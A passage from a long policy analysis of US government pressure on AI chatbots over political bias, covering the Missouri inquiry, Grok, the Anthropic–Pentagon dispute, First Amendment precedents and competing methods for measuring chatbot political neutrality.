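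Bailey asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour anyone for their politics, including by selecting inputs for reasons other than accuracy, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He also asked for all documents about suppressing or demoting inputs to produce a "deliberately curated response", and about the training data, weighting or design that had led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably. In the letter, he described compliance as voluntary. He also cited his authority under Missouri's consumer protection law and suggested that Microsoft might lose a federal immunity from liability.

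Bailey's best argument is that a company misleads its customers if it sells a chatbot as neutral and knows that it isn't, and an attorney general may properly investigate that. But the letter did not identify any advertisement. His office also seems to have been unsure which three chatbots ranked Trump last. It told Microsoft that Copilot was one of them, but the press release quoted in Brown (2025), *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, named ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. Brown, writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, thought the purpose was to create burdensome work for companies that provide information Bailey doesn't like.

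FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* reports that no lawsuit followed, but argues that the threat alone must have put considerable pressure on OpenAI to change its answers. This is plausible, though FIRE gives no evidence that OpenAI changed anything. FIRE also points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, arguing that Biden administration officials violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts.

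Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* discusses Bailey's letters alongside a Republican investigation into the opposite kind of pressure. Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products.

The Missouri inquiry supports the first two premises well. It is weaker evidence about formal audits, because Bailey was a single state official acting under a general consumer law, with no established test and no contract to award. But it shows that an official can start an inquiry based on one question.

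### Grok and uneven enforcement

A government can also impose a political line by applying a neutral rule only to its opponents. A coalition of civil society groups made this kind of complaint about Grok, telling OMB that buying or using it violated the executive order, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Hickok's own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belongs to the coalition. The coalition's examples included Grok's statements that South Africans were committing a "white genocide" and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

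These examples would be a problem under the truth-seeking principle as well as the neutrality principle, because historians have established the approximate death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok wrote that by late March 2026 the administration had taken no action against Grok and was expanding its use. The Pentagon offered it on GenAI.mil, a platform open to more than 3 million military and civilian personnel.

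Favouritism may explain this, but so may timing. xAI signed its 18-month contract with the government in September 2025, three months before OMB issued its memorandum, and OMB asked agencies to modify existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok wrote two weeks after the deadline for agencies to update their procedures. The contract should end around March 2027, and renewing it without examining these complaints would be much harder to defend.

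The complaint is also hard to reconcile with EFF's. Hickok considers the neutrality principles "great principles to aim for" and wants officials to enforce them more strictly, with independent tests. EFF regards enforcement itself as the danger. Both could be right if officials applied the rule strictly to companies they disliked and loosely to the rest. Grok's case is not enough to show that pattern. One would also need evidence that the government had rejected a left-leaning model with comparable faults.

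### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The dispute was about what the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, for. The government never relied on a test of Claude for political bias, though someone who knew about the executive order might assume it had.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions on use and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop those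 too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before.

Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In a memorandum justifying the designation, an under secretary warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". But the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each Claude model before the military uses it, and the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate or had found anything wrong. Before the dispute, officials had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over its restrictions.

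Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one statute were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Officials had argued that they would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the memorandum included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

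Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the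 threats it had in mind.

The dispute is therefore poor evidence about neutrality audits themselves, but it better supports the premise that companies respond to political pressure. GSA, which writes the neutrality clause, suspended Anthropic's models on its platform on the day of the president's post. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A vendor that saw this has reason to avoid being labelled "woke", however carefully the government words its tests.

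### How far a buyer may go under the First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts what the government can do about speech, and private companies may be as partisan as they like. But the government is also a customer, and it could hardly buy anything involving words if it had to treat every viewpoint equally. A public health agency that orders a pamphlet promoting vaccines does not have to pay for one opposing them. Four Supreme Court cases, none about language models, define how far the government can favor some viewpoints when it buys speech.

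In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred family planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federally funded programme. Defenders of the executive order can argue that the government has likewise chosen to pay for neutral answers to federal employees. Critics can point out that the clinics remained free to offer such counselling outside the programme with separate money.

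In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may define the programme it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. It admitted that the line between the two is hard to draw. Critics cite this case to argue that federal contracts should not shape the chatbots that everyone else uses.

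In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of threatening insurers to make them stop doing business with the group. All nine justices agreed that this violated the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade a company to drop it, but they may not threaten to punish the company. Bailey's critics can point out that he had the power to investigate and invoked it in a letter about a political opinion. His defenders can answer that he asked for information, called compliance voluntary and never told Microsoft to change the ranking. Lin used *Vullo* against the Pentagon's argument that its actions concerned Anthropic's business conduct and not its speech.

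*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) dealt with Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court returned both cases to lower courts for further analysis, but the majority wrote that choosing and arranging posts is a form of expression, and that a state may not interfere with it to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". This seems to rule out a law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral. The administration can reply that its order concerns only what agencies buy.

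| Government action | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Buys only chatbots that give its own staff neutral answers | *Rust* | Allowed |
| Refuses to buy from a company unless its public chatbot is neutral too | *Alliance for Open Society* | Probably not allowed |
| Threatens to punish a company unless its chatbot changes a political answer | *Vullo* | Not allowed |
| Requires every chatbot on the market to be politically balanced | *Moody* | Probably not allowed, if the First Amendment protects chatbots' answers |

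The condition in the last row is unsettled. A newspaper's editors choose its words, whereas nobody at OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will say about a particular president. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. FIRE argues that chatbots' answers are speech to which engineers and users both contribute. It warns that without First Amendment protection, officials could dictate the answers without needing to apply pressure.

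On its face, the federal neutrality rule belongs in the first row of the table. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), judged it "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable. R Street, despite its objections, also thought a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely, but Brookings saw serious First Amendment concerns. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, expected the order to raise First Amendment questions but noted that the government may send a message through its spending.

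EFF accepts that the government may buy only services that reflect its own views, but objects to using that power to influence what the public can get. But any very large purchase influences the market. A developer might decide that one neutral model for all customers is cheaper than two separate ones, and the public would then get the government's version without any official demanding it. *Alliance for Open Society* struck down a legal requirement, so it probably does not apply to a commercial incentive of this kind.

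The rule is more vulnerable in how officials apply it. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish collector's contract simply because he had criticised its officials, although courts must weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. A vendor that lost a contract over neutrality could make a similar claim if it had evidence that officials were really punishing its opinions. Lin thought the balancing test did not apply to Anthropic, because a boycott covering private companies' other business went far beyond a customer's powers, and that the government would lose under the test anyway. When she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

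### Replies, and whether they also work for China

The simplest reply is that a buyer has to specify what it is buying. Anthropic's lawyer accepted this, telling the D.C. Circuit that the government could just not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The reply works well for a tool that summarises public comments for an official. It works less well for a chatbot that an agency offers to the public, because its users did not choose it, although the government may also choose its own words when it speaks to citizens. The reply fails for China's Interim Measures, because they apply to services that private companies sell to private users.

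Defenders also say that vendors can keep other versions for other customers. An American company can sell a neutral model to the Energy Department and a conservative or socialist one to everybody else. Changing the system prompt is a cheap way to do this, but a small developer may not be able to afford to train a second model. Chinese companies have some of the same freedom, because the Measures let them offer foreigners a less restricted version. But a user in Shanghai cannot lawfully get that version from a public provider, while a user in Chicago can choose any model on sale.

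A further reply is that developers' choices are already political. Google's instructions to its image generator were a political decision that no voter had approved, and so is a guideline telling raters which of two answers about abortion is fairer. On this argument, if someone must always decide which answers count as correct, an elected government has a better claim to do so than a company. Chinese officials could make nearly the same argument about companies' power, though they could not appeal to elections. The argument shows that developers can give their models a political slant, which most critics accept, but not that the state should correct it. Users can leave a company whose politics they dislike, as Brown says of people who moved between social networks before and after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but they cannot leave their government so easily. The reply would be stronger if a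 few developers held the whole market and shared the same slant.

Finally, defenders can point out that GSA narrowed its clause after people objected. It removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, and then the ban on building in partisan judgments. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Will that the narrower clause would have "significantly fewer harmful effects", though he thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. EFF's Corynne McSherry worried that the remaining phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could be code for excluding whatever officials had decided to call ideological.

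China also softened its rules between draft and final text, dropping the fines and limiting the security assessment to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Both governments were therefore willing to revise their rules, but they differed in what they gave up. GSA took most of the political content out of its clause, while Chinese regulators made the procedure lighter and kept the requirement to uphold core socialist values. An American vendor can also take its objection to a judge who can overrule the president's order, as Lin did in August, whereas the Hangzhou company that failed its first test had to ask its competitors what it had done wrong.

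## Can political neutrality be measured?

The American rules assume that a test can distinguish a neutral model from a slanted one, but the executive order behind them doesn't explain how. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, points out in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration has offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, so no test could certify a model as fully neutral. Other researchers have built tests anyway, and most have found that the leading chatbots lean left. They disagree about how far and about which company's models lean most, partly because they define "neutral" differently.

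### Five meanings of neutral

Under a standard of equal treatment, a model should help both sides of a political dispute equally well. If it writes a persuasive essay for abolishing the death penalty in the United States, it should write an equally good one for keeping it. This standard is attractive to companies and procurement officials because they can apply it without deciding who is right. But it covers only the help a model gives each side on request, so a model could write two excellent essays and still recommend abolition to everyone who asked for its view.

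Another standard requires the model to present both sides in the same answer. Fisher and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism", a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who left "reasonable" vague on purpose. Someone therefore has to decide which views deserve to be included, and giving a weak view as much space as a strong one can mislead the reader.

A model could also refuse to discuss the subject. Refusal is easy to recognise and takes no explicit side, but it makes the model useless for the question, and a model that refuses only one side's requests is plainly biased. Fisher and colleagues also argue that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

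One statistical standard for neutrality is how closely a model's answers match public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes an early tool for measuring this. According to Gallup polls cited in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so a model that matched them would usually support it too. The same model would look extreme in Denmark. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that nobody has argued that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. Researchers have used it mostly because survey data exist.

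Finally, a model could follow the evidence, which is close to what the executive order calls truth-seeking. Good enough studies could settle whether executions deter murder, but not whether they are morally permissible.

### Political questionnaires

The easiest way to test a model is to give it a quiz written for people. Researchers have often used the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or not, with no neutral option. The site then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

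Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them had used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without forcing a choice, four never picked an option, and even the most compliant one did so for only about three-quarters of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the answers that didn't pick an option and found arguments for both sides in 63 and refusals in only six. Most of these answers were what many people would call neutral, and the forcing prompts in the earlier studies were meant to prevent them.

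How a tester forces the choice also affects how models respond. Some of the prompts added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. That made some models more compliant but caused the Llama 2 models to stop answering.

Even small changes in wording affected the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's chart for 2020. When the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post, but still required a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements and a Mistral model did so on 23, while neither switched the other way on any statement.

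*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by arguing that models lean in the same direction across many different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own data partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart however the researchers worded the question. So the test may show which way a model leans under pressure to choose, but it can't show how far, and it gives little indication of what the model would write for a user who didn't insist on a choice. Röttger and colleagues also expected later models to be more stable than the two they tested, which are now very old.

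A score of zero need not match the middle of any country's politics, because the quiz's designers chose the statements and weights. To avoid a foreign scale, Danish researchers used statements from Denmark's own candidate tests, which voters use to compare politicians. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). A local quiz is more relevant to local voters, but it still forces the model to take positions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most of the seven chatbots it tested had guardrails against political answers, but that these were easy to get around. A quiz score may therefore also depend on how hard the tester tries to get around them.

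### Paired requests and the companies' own tests

Prompt-pair tests are more realistic because they use requests people might make. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the most detailed public version. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. A grader then judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused.

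| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 scored far lower than Grok 4 on even-handedness but almost as high on acknowledging opposing views. The two properties therefore differ in practice as well as in theory, and a buyer who asks for "neutrality" has to choose between them or set a target for each.

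Anthropic was testing its own product, and the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. Two other models scored slightly higher than Claude, so the grader shows no obvious bias towards itself. Claude may have gained more from the set-up than from the grader. Anthropic ran Claude with the system prompt from its public chatbot, which instructs it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. Developers who build on Claude don't have to use that prompt, so a federal agency could easily buy a version that behaves differently from the one in the table.

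Anthropic also trains Claude for the qualities that score well on the test. Its *Election safeguards update* says the model is trained to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. This is reasonable if neutrality means having those qualities, but it makes a high score weaker evidence about anything the test leaves out. The test consists of single requests, mostly about American politics, and Anthropic acknowledges that other measures could give quite different results.

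OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a good reason.

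The worst older model scored 0.138, and OpenAI said its GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and even those did not score zero, so zero isn't a realistic pass mark.

OpenAI tested only its own models, and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models it graded. The company left out answers that depend on web search. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones would be higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

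### What people see

Companies can have people from different parties judge the political slant of their models' answers, rather than judging it themselves. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and rated their slant, making 180,126 assessments in all.

Raters, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Stanford's account of the study, reports that they perceived this slant in nearly every model on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in those of seven. Raters found OpenAI's models the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. xAI's models came second,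 although the company had promised unbiased answers. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The most persuasive part of the study is that Democrats and Republicans both saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen it, their own politics might explain the result. Westwood and colleagues also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers more ambivalent and made people see less slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that this effect was strongest among Republicans.

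But readers' perception of slant does not prove that an answer is slanted. In one answer from the study, a model made by Alibaba said the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers had good reason to call that one-sided, but they might also have called an accurate answer to a factual question one-sided. Westwood and colleagues think such misjudgments explain little of their result, because they chose topics that are mainly about values, and they warn policymakers not to rely on perceptions alone.

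Stray and colleagues instead asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of AI models' answers on 20 issues. They grouped people by their position on each issue rather than by party, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). GPT's answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher among people on the liberal side, by 0.06 to 0.10.

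Grok's average gap was only 0.01 because its slants on different issues cancelled out. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. An agency that looked only at the average would pass a model with a noticeable slant on many individual issues.

### The Washington Post's test

In 2026 the Washington Post put about 30 political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, as did 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, 50% of Arya's, 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 40% of Grok 4.3's. The conservative platform Gab says it built Arya on Christian values. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

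The numbers depend heavily on the instructions the Post added. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the models had to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. It repeats the experiment, removing the conditions in stages.

| Condition | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
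|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

It is hard to make two arguments in 30 words, so the first drop isn't surprising. One instruction was not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" alone made the models more likely to argue for one side, though this effect was within the margin of error.

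The last row depends on a political judgment about which disagreements count. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. This removed a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, where the Post had counted "yes" as the right-wing answer. Few Republicans would accept that label, so leaving the question out seems fair, but a threshold other than 30% would give a different score.

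The replication doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral either. Some preference for the left appeared in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, counting answers that discussed both sides. One commenter on the post imagined a model that always mentions both sides and always chooses the left-wing policy. The Post's method would classify such a model as balanced.

The four comparisons between companies give partly different rankings.

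| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: even-handed pairs | 89% | 97% | 94–95% | 96% |
| Westwood and colleagues: perceived left slant | Most | Least | – | Second most |
| Washington Post, as reported by The Decoder: left-leaning arguments only | 80% | 7% | 43% | 40% |
| Stray and colleagues: liberal minus conservative approval | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

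OpenAI's models come last on all four tests. This is decent evidence of a real difference, since the tests use methods that have little in common. xAI's models range from first to second-last. Some of that variation must come from the versions tested, which ran from Grok 4 and earlier to Grok 4.3, and some from the tests themselves. Nobody has run all four tests on the same models, so there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

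### Models as graders

A company that wants to test thousands of answers after every update can't pay people to read them all, so it uses another model to read them. Models are good at simple sorting, such as deciding whether a text agrees or disagrees with a statement. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 for this task, it matched human readers on at least 99% of the answers checked.

Judging neutrality is harder. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral ones left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that mislabelled neutral text as left-leaning would report a left-wing slant in a model that had none. If a developer then trained the model until the grader rated it neutral, the model would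 lean right.

Evaluators usually check for such faults by comparing graders. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both judged for even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes. Their disagreements can be more informative. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had requested. Either grader's position is defensible, depending on whether a polite evasion counts as equal treatment.

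In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), AI models graded articles using an eight-part definition of neutrality. When the researchers repeated part of the test without the definition, the models gave exactly the same label 86.25% of the time. This is encouraging for consistency, but it also suggests that a standard of neutrality was already built into the models and that the written definition changed it only a little. An agency that writes its own definition into a test may therefore get results based largely on the grading model's standard.

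The most useful checks on a grading model hide identifying details from it or compare its scores with human judgments. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat two countries differently in the same conflict. Masking the countries' names for some of the grading barely changed the scores. Two people also judged 50 pairs without seeing the grading model's scores and agreed with it reasonably well. Testers could also mask party names, though a reader can usually recognise a party from its arguments.

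Self-grading also happens outside companies. Fisher and colleagues, who are mostly academics, used GPT-4o to label answers from four models, including GPT-4o itself, which came closest to the behaviour they wanted. On a small sample, human checkers agreed with one another or with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time. The LessWrong author used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic to score those companies' older ones, then checked some of the results by hand. Westwood and colleagues and Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by using human raters.

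### One answer under three standards

Consider a question on which evidence and public opinion could point in different directions: should the United States put a tariff on all imports? Suppose that a poll finds 55% of the public in favour, and that a model gives this invented answer:

> A general tariff would probably leave Americans poorer. Most studies of past tariffs find that consumers and businesses in the importing country pay much of the cost, and that retaliation hurts exporters.

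The answer passes on fidelity to evidence. The LessWrong post cites tariffs as a case with ample evidence of harm, and the answer reports that evidence with suitable caution. A strict grader might object to "probably not", because someone could accept the cost for the sake of a domestic steel industry.

As a presentation of both sides, it fails. It doesn't mention protecting industries that matter in wartime, or using tariffs as a bargaining tool.

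It also fails on closeness to public opinion, because a model that gave this answer every time would never match the position that 55% of the public holds.

A developer could rewrite the answer to repair any one of these failures, but often at the cost of another.

| Answer | Fidelity to evidence | Both sides | Closeness to public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the tariff and cites the studies | Pass | Fail | Fail |
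| One paragraph for and one against, with nothing on which has better support | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Supports the tariff in 55 of 100 conversations and opposes it in 45 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gives both cases, reports that most studies find a net cost, and leaves the choice to the user | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The last answer seems the best of the four. It still might not satisfy supporters of the tariff, who would read a fair summary of their case followed by the statement that most of the research is against them. If an auditor measured neutrality by asking people whether they saw a slant, this answer could score worse than the vague one in the second row.

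The table omits equal treatment because an auditor can't judge it from one answer. The auditor would also have to request one essay for the tariff and another against it. The model that gave the original answer might write both equally well and pass this test.

### When accuracy and balance conflict

The executive order requires models to be truthful and neutral, as if the two were always compatible. They mostly are on questions about values. An accurate answer about the death penalty, for example, can report what is known about deterrence and then explain why people who accept the same facts still disagree.

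Neutrality conflicts with accuracy when a political position rests on a factual claim that the evidence doesn't support. The Energy Department's clause requires factual and accurate answers, but it also forbids default answers that disadvantage any viewpoint, and it doesn't rank the two duties. If a user asks whether human activity is changing the climate, a truthful answer disadvantages the view that it isn't. A sensible official would put accuracy first, but a contractor can't be sure that will happen, so the safest course may be to describe the matter as disputed.

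This conflict could also account for some of the measured slant. The LessWrong author cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who trained reward models (the programs that score answers during post-training) solely to prefer truthful statements. The reward models still acquired a modest left-wing lean. The evidence on some disputed subjects may currently favour positions that Americans associate with the left, or the people who chose the "truthful" statements may have had a slant. The first explanation could not account for most of what Westwood and colleagues found, given their choice of topics. The Decoder similarly cautions that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

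Unfortunately, the best human studies provide the least evidence on this problem. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that answers that must satisfy both sides will tend to be factual, since either side can object to a falsehood, but they haven't tested this. Hall told Harrison that his group planned to study questions with clear factual answers. He thought people might see a model as biased when it simply told them the facts.

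Scoring accuracy and slant together doesn't solve the problem either. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show how many answers were biased. A developer trying to reduce it would need separate scores for accuracy, bias and sourcing, particularly if correcting one made another worse.

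### Is an approximation good enough?

Fisher and colleagues' most basic argument against full neutrality is that every response to a political question favours something. They say that a moderate answer is also a political position, that silence helps the stronger side, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. They add that developers can't remove every bias from training data and human ratings, and that a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular conversation because its answers vary.

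They also argue that nobody could verify full neutrality, because that would require either tracing all the effects of an answer, if neutrality means neutral consequences, or seeing into a developer's mind, if it means neutral intent. The difficulty of verifying intent is also a problem for the executive order's ban on intentional slant, although courts regularly decide questions of intent on imperfect evidence.

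From this they conclude that developers should aim for approximations. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight techniques:

- In a single answer, the model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased.
- Across a whole system, the developer can treat all users and topics alike, adapt the model to each user's politics, or publish the model's known biases.
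- Across the market, many models with different slants can compete.

Each technique has a tradeoff. Adapting a model's answers to the user respects their choice but may reinforce what they already think. Publishing a model's biases helps people choose which model to use, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can sway even users who know about its bias. They propose a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's leanings on several dimensions instead of a single grade.

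The argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Few buyers need a perfectly neutral model, just as few need a perfectly accurate scale. The harder problem is that judging which of two models is closer to neutral requires some idea of what neutral means, and the eight techniques imply different definitions. For example, adapting to each user is nearly the opposite of treating all users alike.

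In their experiment, Fisher and colleagues decided that questions about universal human rights needed a direct answer rather than a balanced one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly because it presented several views on 68.8% of these questions and avoided answering another 16.7%. The same answers would have done well on a test that rewarded presenting both sides. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective.

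Stray and colleagues offer the best reply from people who think a workable test exists. They let people on opposing sides of an issue decide whether an answer is acceptable. An answer is neutral, on their definition, if it gets as much approval as possible from both sides and about the same amount from each. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval that answer $y$ receives from the two sides. The researchers first discard any answer that another one beats with one side without losing approval from the other. From the set that remains, $\mathcal{P}$, they pick the answer with the smallest gap:

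$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

The first step matters because an answer can be balanced but still bad. A refusal that annoyed both sides equally would have no gap, but the first step would eliminate it if another answer pleased both sides more. Grok's default answers had almost no average gap, yet they passed this step on only 5% of the issues.

The researchers compared five models' default answers with three kinds of answer they had GPT write: one supporting each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The balanced answer had an average approval score of 0.69 among liberals and 0.68 among conservatives, and it ranked first on 60% of the issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side.

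This method answers the claim that every test must build in its author's idea of the centre. It doesn't need a left-right scale, which is useful because views on the death penalty and labour unions fit that scale poorly. It could work in any country and allows for more than two sides. If people who strongly disagree about gun control accept the same answer about it, it's hard to see what further neutrality an agency could want on that subject.

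The measurement still depends on the researchers' judgment, because they chose the 20 issues and the survey question that divides people on each one. The winning answer is also only the best of the eight they had for each prompt. An average of 0.68 is slightly below 0.75, the score for simply agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response". On some issues, people object to balance itself. Conservatives' approval of answers on abortion fell by 26% when the answers included a paragraph presenting the other side, and one participant wrote of school vouchers that there are "not two sides of this coin".

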